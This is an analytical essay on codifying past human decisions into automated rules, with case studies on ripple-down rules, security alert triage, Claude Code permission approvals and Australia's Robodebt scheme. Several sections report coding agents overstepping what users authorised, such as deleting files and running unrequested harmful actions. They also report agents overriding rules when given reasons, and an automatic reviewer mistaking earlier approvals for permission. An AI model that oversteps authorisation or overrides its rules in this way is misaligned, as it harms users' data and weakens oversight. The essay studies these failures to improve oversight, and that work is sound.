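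Members of the PEIRS team founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers have built more than 800 sets of rules. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. The total was at most 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which matches the company's figure of a minute or two. Paul Compton, one of the method's developers, has a small shareholding in the company.

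The two minutes it takes to write an exception don't include the time needed to find the mistake. At St Vincent's, a pathologist checked the program's comments for errors before they went out. The company's customers now send out more than 80% of patient-specific reports without a person checking them. Nobody will add an exception for a mistake in those reports unless a doctor complains or an audit finds it.

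Exceptions also accumulate. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes a tree with exceptions nested five levels deep, in which one example passes through nine rules before the program reaches an answer. A person can correct such a tree one case at a time without understanding the whole, but would struggle to describe the overall policy it implements.

The best evidence on what happens to old exceptions comes from computer security. Security teams write detection rules that raise an alert when, say, a program reads stored passwords. If a harmless program keeps triggering the alert, an analyst adds an exception for it. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of these rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in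 force after three years.

An old exception may still be right, so these figures don't show how many exceptions maintainers should have removed. But maintainers were no more likely to remove an exception when the rule it applied to was the collection's only defence against a particular kind of attack, which suggests that they weren't choosing by risk. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that adding an exception solves an immediate problem for somebody, but nobody has the job of removing it. Removal also takes more knowledge, because a maintainer must find out why the exception exists and whether anything now depends on it.

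Some exceptions are easy to exploit. Of those that identify a harmless program by its location or filename, 64.1% would also cover an attacker's program if the attacker gave it the right name. The refund desk's strike exception has a similar weakness if customers only have to mention a strike, so the desk's program should check the courier's records instead.

### Classifiers trained on past rulings

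A classifier finds the pattern in past rulings statistically, so nobody has to state the conditions. But it may learn features that only happened to go with the answer in the training cases. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* summarises an IBM comparison of several methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules, which people write by hand, did about as well as statistical learning on addresses from the region that supplied the training data. The rules did much better on addresses from all over India, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

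Security analysts produce many rulings to learn from, because they triage alerts all day, closing the harmless ones and investigating the rest. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier that the security company Sophos trained on these decisions. The classifier was developed on six months of data containing about 1.2 million alerts, of which analysts had investigated 13%.

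AACT scores each new alert by predicting whether an analyst would investigate it. Much of its input is what analysts did, both recently and over a longer period, with alerts of the same category or alerts involving the same user, machine or address at the same customer. If analysts have just begun investigating alerts from one address, the next alert from that address can score higher immediately, without anyone retraining the model. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold and shows analysts the rest in order of priority.

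In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its false negative rate, usually defined as the share of alerts needing investigation that the system closed, was 1.36%. If 13% of the live alerts needed investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700. Sophos may have missed fewer attacks than that, because an investigation in the development data contained more than five alerts on average, and the other alerts in the same investigation may have reached an analyst.

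Because AACT learns from analysts' decisions, it also copies their habitual mistakes, which this rate may not reveal. As it closes more alerts, analysts make fewer new decisions for it to learn from. The designers of such a system have to keep its closures out of the record of human decisions, or it will start learning from its own predictions.

Correcting a classifier is harder than correcting a table or a tree because no single line contains the mistake. Staff can lower the threshold, which sends more alerts of every kind to analysts, or they can supply new examples and see whether the scores change. A practical alternative is to put a few written rules in front of the classifier. Sophos filters its alerts by rule before AACT scores them.

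### From rulings to written instructions

A language model can turn past rulings into written instructions, which staff can read and edit. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) did this for security alerts at a large company. For each of four kinds of alert, a model used 100 past cases to write a guide for an AI agent, with general principles, a procedure, lessons and edge cases. The agent applied the guide to the same cases, and a model revised the guide based on the agent's errors, concentrating on missed threats.

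The system would release a guide only if the agent using it caught every threat among the 100 cases. If no version met that standard, all alerts would go to analysts. For one kind of alert, involving stolen login credentials, the agent's accuracy on these cases rose from 22% to 91%.

The requirement is weaker than it sounds because the credentials set contained only eight threats. By the method used for the refund desk, catching all eight is consistent with missing as many as 31% of future threats. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the system kept revising the guide until it passed on those same cases. When Chen and colleagues tested the guides on 150 later alerts of each kind, agents caught every threat in three of the four sets but only 80.7% in the other. With two competing methods of improving written instructions, agents caught between 49% and 58% of the threats in that set.

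When standards change, REFINE discards its old cases and writes a new guide from the latest ones, while ripple-down rules keep each stored case as a check on future changes. Chen and colleagues give a good reason for starting afresh. An address that once signalled an attack becomes harmless after the company blocks it, so a rule that must still agree with the old ruling would be wrong. But starting afresh can lose the answer to a rare case that doesn't appear in the latest hundred. The refund desk could keep its old cases and have someone reread them before each revision, removing those that no longer reflect the shop's policy.

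### Instructions compiled from corrections: Forge Decision Context

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Forge Decision Context, builds its instructions from the corrections people make while working with an agent. It does so in several steps:

1. It looks for corrections in the conversation by searching for words such as "wrong" and "instead", and a language model judges the unclear messages.
2. It groups successive corrections from the same person, ending the group when that person accepts the result.
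3. A separate model examines only the agent's use of tools and looks for recurring failures, including those the agent eventually overcame.
4. A language model compiles each group of corrections, and each pattern of failure, into a short command with a trigger.
5. The system merges duplicate rules and marks conflicts between people.
6. It supplies each rule to the agent when the rule becomes relevant.

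Some rules depend on facts the agent doesn't have at the start. For example, an instruction about customers with overdue bills is useful only after the agent has looked up the customer's account, so the system searches for matching rules again between tool calls. The system supplies general formatting rules before the agent begins, because a search for text similar to "summarise Beta Inc." would not find "put USD next to amounts".

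The system's 95% compliance score, against 55% for plain retrieval, comes from all these steps together. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tested intermediate versions, which scored 63%, 70% and 82%, but each changed several things at once, so the effect of each step can't be separated. The final system scored between 93% and 97% with five other language models. In a separate test on 54 scenarios, agents complied only 69% of the time with the original correction still in the conversation, and 90% when they also had the compiled rules.

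The system takes more computing to set up but less to run. Compiling the rules for a scenario uses 25,185 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Each later query uses 5,621 tokens, compared with 11,871 for plain retrieval, so the extra cost pays for itself after about

25,185 / (11,871 − 5,621) ≈ 4 queries

This includes only the cost of computing. A company would also have to pay people to check whether the rules were right, and for a rule about refunds, that could easily cost more than the tokens.

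Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule left compliance the same or slightly lower on every model tested. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that an agent given a reason sometimes decided to override the rule. Overriding the rule is a failure if it applies, but could be an advantage in a case its author never considered. It is sensible to give the agent only the command and keep the reason in the log, where staff can consult it when they revise the rule.

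An instruction doesn't guarantee its result as a table does, because the agent may overlook it or apply it too widely. Forge Decision Context scored zero on two scenarios and 40% on one that tested whether a rule applied only under the right conditions. Editing a rule takes seconds, but Vahdat and Vaezipoor advise retesting whenever the model changes, since a new model may respond differently to the same words in the same place.

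The same team built the system, the benchmark and the scoring guidelines, and adapted the rival memory systems, which scored between 12% and 49%. The team may have designed scenarios around problems it already knew how to solve, and the rival systems might do better with other settings. The benchmark covers only two kinds of work, financial analysis and customer support. An independent test on corrections from a real workplace would be more convincing.

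When users disagree, the system gives priority to the rule of whoever is asking, which suits personal tastes better than company policy. If one analyst wants revenue reported by quarter and another by year, each can have their own version. For anyone else, the system counts corrections rather than people when it looks for a majority, so one persistent user could outweigh two others. At the refund desk, following whoever is asking would make a customer's refund depend on which employee's agent handled the claim, so the manager would need to settle the disagreement before compiling any rule.

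## When recorded approvals were not careful judgements

The refund desk approved 118 of 120 claims. Nearly all of them may have deserved a refund, or staff may have approved whatever appeared on their screens. If 2% of claims deserve refusal, a careful arbiter would refuse only two or three more of a month's 120 claims than an arbiter who approves everything without reading it.

The same problem arises on a much larger scale with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user's permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user's answer to each of these small escalations is a ruling.

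### Two readings of a 97% approval rate

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93%, from March 2026, and attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

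Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work and 3% of its permission prompts. Users are clearly willing to say no, but even attentive users would reject fewer prompts than plans. A plan contains many choices to disagree with, and a user may send back a sound plan just to refine it, while a permission prompt often concerns one routine command.

An attentive reviewer can also have a very high approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real actions referred to it, but denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. An approval rate mostly reflects how many bad cases arrive, so to judge a reviewer one has to know how it rules on those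 cases.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so an approved deletion is probably better evidence of judgement than an approved file search.

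Some users supervise the agent in other ways. In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers who watch and interrupt an agent review its permission requests less closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The rise could reflect growing trust as well as fatigue.

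Either way, these approvals are a poor basis for a rule. A developer who approves a command because they plan to check the result has not judged the command safe to run without that check.

### From narrow approvals to a rule for everything

When Claude Code requests permission to run a command, the user can sometimes choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing this for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, saves a permission for `npm test` followed by anything else, valid throughout the project. Users can also write these permissions by hand, and a one-word change can greatly widen what they allow. `git log *` lets the agent view a project's history, while `git *` allows every Git command, including those that discard work. A permission for `python *` is broader still, because Python will run any program the agent gives it.

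As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar programs that were "essentially equivalent in practice". Nearly all the people with a standing permission therefore had a very broad one if these are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of only those with a permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

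*Stop asking me* (2026) is a developer's account of arriving at such a rule while using Claude Code. During a software release, the agent asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read some logs. The developer tried listing more than 80 permitted kinds of command, but the interruptions continued. In one project, 226 one-off permissions had piled up. The developer replaced them "in five minutes" with permission for every shell command except three that would delete the whole disk or the user's home folder.

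Those 226 approvals were evidence about log reads, database queries and other specific commands. More approvals of the same commands would have revealed nothing about other kinds. The developer acknowledges that the new rule allowed far more than the log reads, but still prefers it for development work. That preference assumes that releasing software and sending messages remain separate decisions, but the configuration file does not include this condition.

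Software can also widen a permission beyond what the user intended. *Command Allowlist*, an August 2026 bug report about the coding tool Cursor, describes a user who approved a simulated deletion of one file and clicked "Always run". Cursor stored a permission for the deletion command without the filename or the simulation option. The agent could then delete a different file and an entire folder without asking. A reply on Cursor's forum agreed that the button shouldn't widen permissions in this way.

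Careful reading doesn't help if the approval prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information; some reports fell into both groups. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises everything in the script, but the prompt shows none of its contents. Because the study collected only reports of damage, it can't show how often standing permissions lead to harm.

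### The experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic's alternative to manual approval is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. To compare it with human review, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no damage.

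The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little as a second check. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six of them, raising the combined share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

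Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been those who clicked through fastest.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a reason to want this result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and a developer with a real database at risk might have been more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more attentive than usual. The 13.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how developers behave at work, although only a very large correction would close the gap with 89%.

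A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the comparison also needs a false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by its employees' agents. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an 89% success rate still lets through 11% of dangerous commands, but thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK".

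People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in a study that took about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 scripted actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

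Their prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. There were only 18 prompts, and participants should have refused more than a third of them, so they had regular reminders to pay attention. The actions were also quite different from dangerous shell commands, so the two studies don't show how much each condition contributed.

Another 35 participants first wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Most of them didn't want to decide in advance, even though many of their later approvals would have looked like a consistent policy in a log. Salerno and colleagues likewise advise designers not to treat repeated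 approvals as stable preferences.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

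These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind.

Users also chose their own mode, and some return to manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to check each action on live infrastructure by hand. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual review works well. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode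 lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives them more opportunities to do harm. The grading model may have made mistakes too. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but supports it only weakly, because Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random.

### A reviewer with criteria of its own

If Anthropic had trained a model to reproduce its testers' answers, the model would have learned to approve most dangerous commands. The Sophos classifier for security alerts has the same risk. Auto mode instead applies written criteria, so it can refuse actions that most users would have approved.

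In the procedure Anthropic describes, read-only actions and edits inside the project generally go ahead without review. For other actions, the reviewing model first checks a list of prohibited actions, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and then a list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares it needs. Finally, it checks whether the user asked for this particular action. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

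The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A human arbiter who reads only the agent's account of a conflict might be misled in the same way.

Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules that allow all shell commands, or anything run through Python, stop applying when a session enters auto mode and return when it leaves. Narrow rules, such as permission to run `npm test`, stay in force. If a user approves a blocked action in conversation, the approval covers only that action unless the user says it is a standing permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit in Codex, where a user who overrides a refusal approves only that exact action, for one retry.

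Written criteria do not prevent every mistake. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, auto mode missed about nine, or 17%. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%, by the method used for the refund desk. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". The developer with 226 permissions made a similar mistake on a larger scale.

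Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The case for automation here depends on how carefully people actually review, so an organisation has to find that out before deciding.

A poor record can still help test a rule that wasn't copied from it. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A refusal takes more effort than another click on "approve", so it is more likely to reflect a judgement. The refund desk could also use its own refusals and later complaints as test cases, after someone has checked that the refusals were right.

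### How to tell judgement from habit

Decision time is the easiest sign to collect. If a claim takes 30 seconds to read and an arbiter approves it in three, the arbiter hasn't read it. A slow approval is weaker evidence of care, because the arbiter may have been interrupted. Speed can also come from experience, so it helps to compare each person's times on routine and unusual claims, since someone who is reading should usually slow down at something unexpected. The participants in Yan's experiment who ruled on every action took about eight seconds each, which was enough to refuse many of the unrequested ones.

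Refusal rates are more informative when the manager breaks them down by type of request. If more deletions than file searches are unwanted, an attentive arbiter should refuse deletions more often. Habit is a likely explanation if an arbiter approves both at the same rate, or refuses less often as a shift goes on while the mix of cases stays the same. An overall approval rate of 97% can hide either pattern.

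Planted test cases measure attention directly. The manager writes claims that clearly deserve refusal and mixes them with real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The share that arbiters refuse is their catch rate. If they never refuse a claim that deserves payment, then

share of real claims deserving refusal = observed refusal rate / catch rate

The desk's observed refusal rate is 1.7%. If arbiters catch every planted claim, 1.7% is the best estimate of how many real claims deserve refusal. If they catch half, the estimate doubles to 3.3%. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the estimate rises to about 12%, or 15 claims a month. The desk would then be paying roughly £500 a month in about 13 undeserved refunds, and a rule based on the log would keep approving such refunds.

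This correction works only if the faults in planted claims are about as easy to spot as those in real bad claims. If they are too obvious, the arbiters look more careful than they are, and if even a careful reader could not find them, the arbiters look careless. Every planted claim should therefore contain a visible reason for refusal, such as a delivery date that contradicts the complaint. The manager should spread planted claims across arbiters and times of day, make sure that approving one sends no money, and remove them from the log before calculating anything else. Telling staff that some claims are planted, without saying which, is fairer to them and may improve their attention. If it does, approvals made before the planted claims were introduced may have been less careful than the results suggest.

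If the catch rate is low, the manager could reduce the number of claims that reach each arbiter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. In an internal example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within limits set in advance. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Four of its seven denials led the agent to a safer method, and the other three made it stop and ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

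The refund desk could similarly write criteria from its refund policy. For example, it might pay when the courier's records confirm the delay and the customer has made no more than one earlier claim that year. To test the criteria, the manager could give two experienced arbiters a random sample of 100 old claims, with the original rulings hidden and enough time to read each claim. Their answers would be a better standard for the rule than the 118 approvals in the log.

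## When the original judgements rested on other facts, questions or cases

A rule based on careful rulings can still be bad if the rulings relied on facts that were not recorded. Suppose the refund desk's arbiters read every claim and telephone the courier whenever a delivery date looks odd, but the log records only the claim and the approval. A rule copied from the log would pay such claims without the courier's answer, which had settled the original ones. The rule can also go wrong if the arbiters were answering a different question from the one it has to answer, or if they saw only some of the cases it will decide.

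### Robodebt: from a reason to investigate to proof of a debt

Australia's welfare system once had a step much like the call to the courier. Many Australian benefits depend on fortnightly earnings, which recipients had to report each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the income employers had declared to the tax office, often as one total for the financial year. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, puts the number of mismatches at about 300,000 a year. Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

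A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, because the person might have earned the money before or after the time on benefits. The department therefore scored the mismatches for risk and investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest scores. An officer read the file and asked the recipient for an explanation. If that didn't settle it, the officer required employers to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks, according to the overview of a later public inquiry, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

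Robodebt, which the department piloted in 2015 and ended in November 2019, dropped the officer's inquiries. The department wrote to recipients asking them to explain the mismatch, and from 2016 it asked them to do so through a website. If they did not reply, or did not explain it well enough, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights the employer's declaration covered, treated the result as the person's real income and calculated a debt. The same happened to many people who logged on and confirmed the employer's total, because nobody had warned them how the department would use their answer.

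### How averaging created debts

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (all amounts are in Australian dollars). Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar they earn reduces it by 50 cents.

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on the benefit with no earnings. She reports this correctly and receives $6,500, all of which she is entitled to. Her employer declares $26,000 for the year without giving narrower dates. Averaging gives:

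averaged income per fortnight = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000

benefit due at that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

alleged overpayment = 13 × (500 − 50) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but the department would demand $5,850 and could add a 10% penalty of $585. Exact employment dates would have prevented this mistake, because her income would then have been averaged over only the fortnights she worked. They would not have helped someone whose shifts in the same job varied from week to week.

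Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose a man claims the benefit all year, earns $200 every second fortnight and reports none of it. He has been overpaid $50 in each of the 13 fortnights he worked, a total of $650. His average income is $100 a fortnight, which he may earn without losing any benefit, so averaging shows no debt. Glenn acknowledged that averaging favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others.

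It was odd to assume that the people affected by robodebt had steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that 75% of them were on Newstart or Youth Allowance. Only 20% to 40% of people on these payments had any earnings while receiving them.

One of Glenn's cases shows that an officer could still correct a debt the online system had got wrong. Ms C had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013, and the system gave her a debt of $4,386.09. She struggled to collect payslips because one employer had closed and another had archived its records. Five weeks after she asked for a reassessment, a debt collector demanded the full amount. An officer later recalculated the debt by hand and reduced it to $507.55.

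### What the officers had contributed

The officers had obtained evidence recipients might be unable to get themselves. Robodebt made recipients responsible for finding it, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also left the compliance team's telephone number out of the early letters to push recipients towards the website.

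In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

About 20% of Robodebt cases ended without a debt, much the same share as when officers investigated by hand. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though Glenn found some reassurance in their similarity. An officer who raised a debt had usually looked for evidence of it, whereas the online system could raise one because a letter had gone to an old address. The older figure also came from the 20,000 riskiest mismatches. Robodebt added lower-risk mismatches, more of which should have ended without a debt, so the unchanged share was a warning sign.

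Glenn also wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. Almost any rule that applied its own formula correctly would pass that test. The formula's main weakness was that the department had stopped collecting the information that used to correct it.

In an intermediate stage from July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches. These were generally higher-risk cases, and everyone who responded had spoken to an officer who could listen, make judgements and enter the data correctly. Success at this stage would therefore have been weak evidence of how the website would handle lower-risk cases without an officer. Glenn thought the project's managers had missed the importance of both differences.

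The savings forecast did not account for the same change in caseload. The government expected gross savings of $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, or about $1,270 per review. The Royal Commission pointed out that officers had already investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches for each of those years, and had probably recovered most of the money there was to recover.

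### What was automated and what was unlawful

Computers compared the records, sent letters, averaged incomes and issued debts, but the central legal fault was relying on the averages alone. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a class action by people with these debts, Murphy (2021) declared debt decisions invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that someone earned more than they had reported. A decision could stand if other evidence, such as steady pay, supported that assumption.

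The declaration does not distinguish between averaging done by a person and averaging done by a program, so a debt that an officer calculated by hand from averaged income alone was as invalid as one from the website. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff at the agency that succeeded the department, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the programme's versions.

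An automated letter did not make every later debt invalid, either. Some people responded with payslips or bank statements, and the department calculated their debts from those. They argued that the letter made these debts invalid too, but Murphy thought this claim would probably fail.

Before Robodebt, officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual income. A log of their calculations might have recorded only the averaging. Robodebt used the same calculation without the recipient's agreement, which could have justified it.

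Copying the officers' other calculations would not have been safe either. Klapdor, in *Miscalculation*, describes a separate unlawful method called income apportionment. If someone's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights and it was unclear when they had earned the money, the department spread their pay across both. In Klapdor's example, a person's benefit over two fortnights comes to $526.50 using reported earnings but $463.80 using apportioned earnings, so a review would find a false overpayment of $62.70.

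Apportionment dates back to at least 1991, and officials can't establish when or why it began. It may have affected 5.3 million debts totalling $4.3 billion, probably including many of the Robodebt-era debts that the department calculated from payslips. The public learned that apportionment was unlawful only in 2023, two years after Murphy's judgment. Decades of consistent calculations hadn't exposed the mistake because everyone who used the method made the same mistake. An organisation that wants to codify its staff's practice should have a lawyer compare that practice with the law, even if the staff agree.

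### Rulings against the rule

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that the income averaging planned for Robodebt might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled staff at the policy department while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during its 2017 investigation. It found that four other people referred by the Royal Commission had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

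Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. By the end of May 2017, its members had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The department did not challenge these decisions in a higher forum. It corrected the individual debts and continued to average everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other recipients could not easily find out that people in their position were winning.

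These 29 rulings deserved far more weight than their number suggests, because tribunal members had heard the recipient's side and considered the legal question. Hundreds of thousands of debts went unchallenged, often only because someone had not understood a letter or had not felt able to appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues.

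The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that such income could not establish a debt. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It later agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Recipients described severe distress, and some families attributed suicides to the debts.

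The class action settled for $112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known that supported a new claim of deliberate or reckless misuse of public office. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million in June 2026, including up to $475 million in compensation. The last individually assessed payments may not arrive until July 2028.

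### Describing something or judging it

A rule with all the right facts can also go wrong if people recorded them for another purpose. A landlord might want a program to detect violations of a building's ban on aggressive dogs. The landlord could ask people whether each dog in a set of photographs looks aggressive and train the program on their answers, or could show people the ban and ask whether each dog violates it. People answer these two similar questions differently.

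In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with pictures of dogs, clothing and meals, and with online comments. One group of participants reported whether each item had certain factual features, without knowing the rule. The researchers used those answers to determine whether the item broke the rule. Another group read the rule and judged for themselves whether each item broke it.

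The factual answers produced more violations than the judgements of people who knew the rule, by about 8 percentage points for the dress code and 20 for the dogs. If the building screened 1,000 similar dogs, using the factual answers could therefore mean about 200 more rejections.

Knowing the consequences may make people more lenient. Someone asked only to describe a dog might call it aggressive because it is showing its teeth, but if they know the owner may have to give up the dog, they might want clearer evidence or notice that it is playing.

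Combining several factual answers can also inflate the number of violations. Suppose a rule forbids any of three features, and people wrongly report each one in 5% of acceptable items. If the mistakes are independent, the share of acceptable items that appear to break the rule is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A person judging the whole item might overlook a doubtful feature that this calculation counts as a violation.

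Models trained on factual labels reproduced the difference. They were more likely to find violations where people who knew the rule saw none, and did worst on items that people disagreed about. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the choice of question could affect a model's performance more than factors such as the amount of training data, so collecting more labels of the wrong kind would not fix the problem.

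Judgements made with the rule in view can also reflect sympathy or prejudice as well as a sensible reading of the rule, and they go out of date when the rule changes. But a factual label such as "the dog is showing its teeth" remains usable under a new policy. An organisation can collect both by asking people first what they see and then whether the rule forbids it. If the two answers conflict, the wording of the rule probably needs work.

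The refund desk could make this mistake with data it already has. Suppose staff tag complaints as "late" so that the shop can compare couriers. They might reasonably tag a parcel that came an hour after the promised time. If the manager later makes it a rule to refund every complaint tagged "late", the shop will refund customers whom the same staff would have refused.

### Cases the arbiters never saw

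Arbiters rule only on the cases that reach them, and those are rarely typical. Officers investigated about 7% of Australia's income mismatches, chosen because they looked suspicious. Suppose 80% of those 20,000 cases involved a real debt, but only 20% of the other 280,000 did. (The second figure is invented.) The share of all mismatches with a real debt would then be

(16,000 + 56,000) / 300,000 = 24%

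A rule that treated every mismatch as a debt would look 80% accurate in the officers' files and be 24% accurate in use.

At the refund desk, arbiters see a late-delivery claim only if the fraud agent has objected to it. If the rule will decide only such claims, the log covers the right cases. But if the shop plans to switch off the fraud agent and let the rule decide every late-delivery claim, the manager also needs rulings on a sample of claims that the agent did not object to.

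Even when arbiters see every case, their decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. When a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, one concern is whether the defendant will come back to court, which can be observed only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes a program needs to learn from, called "labels", are known only for some cases, depending on what was decided. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem arises in many other decisions that screen people in or out.

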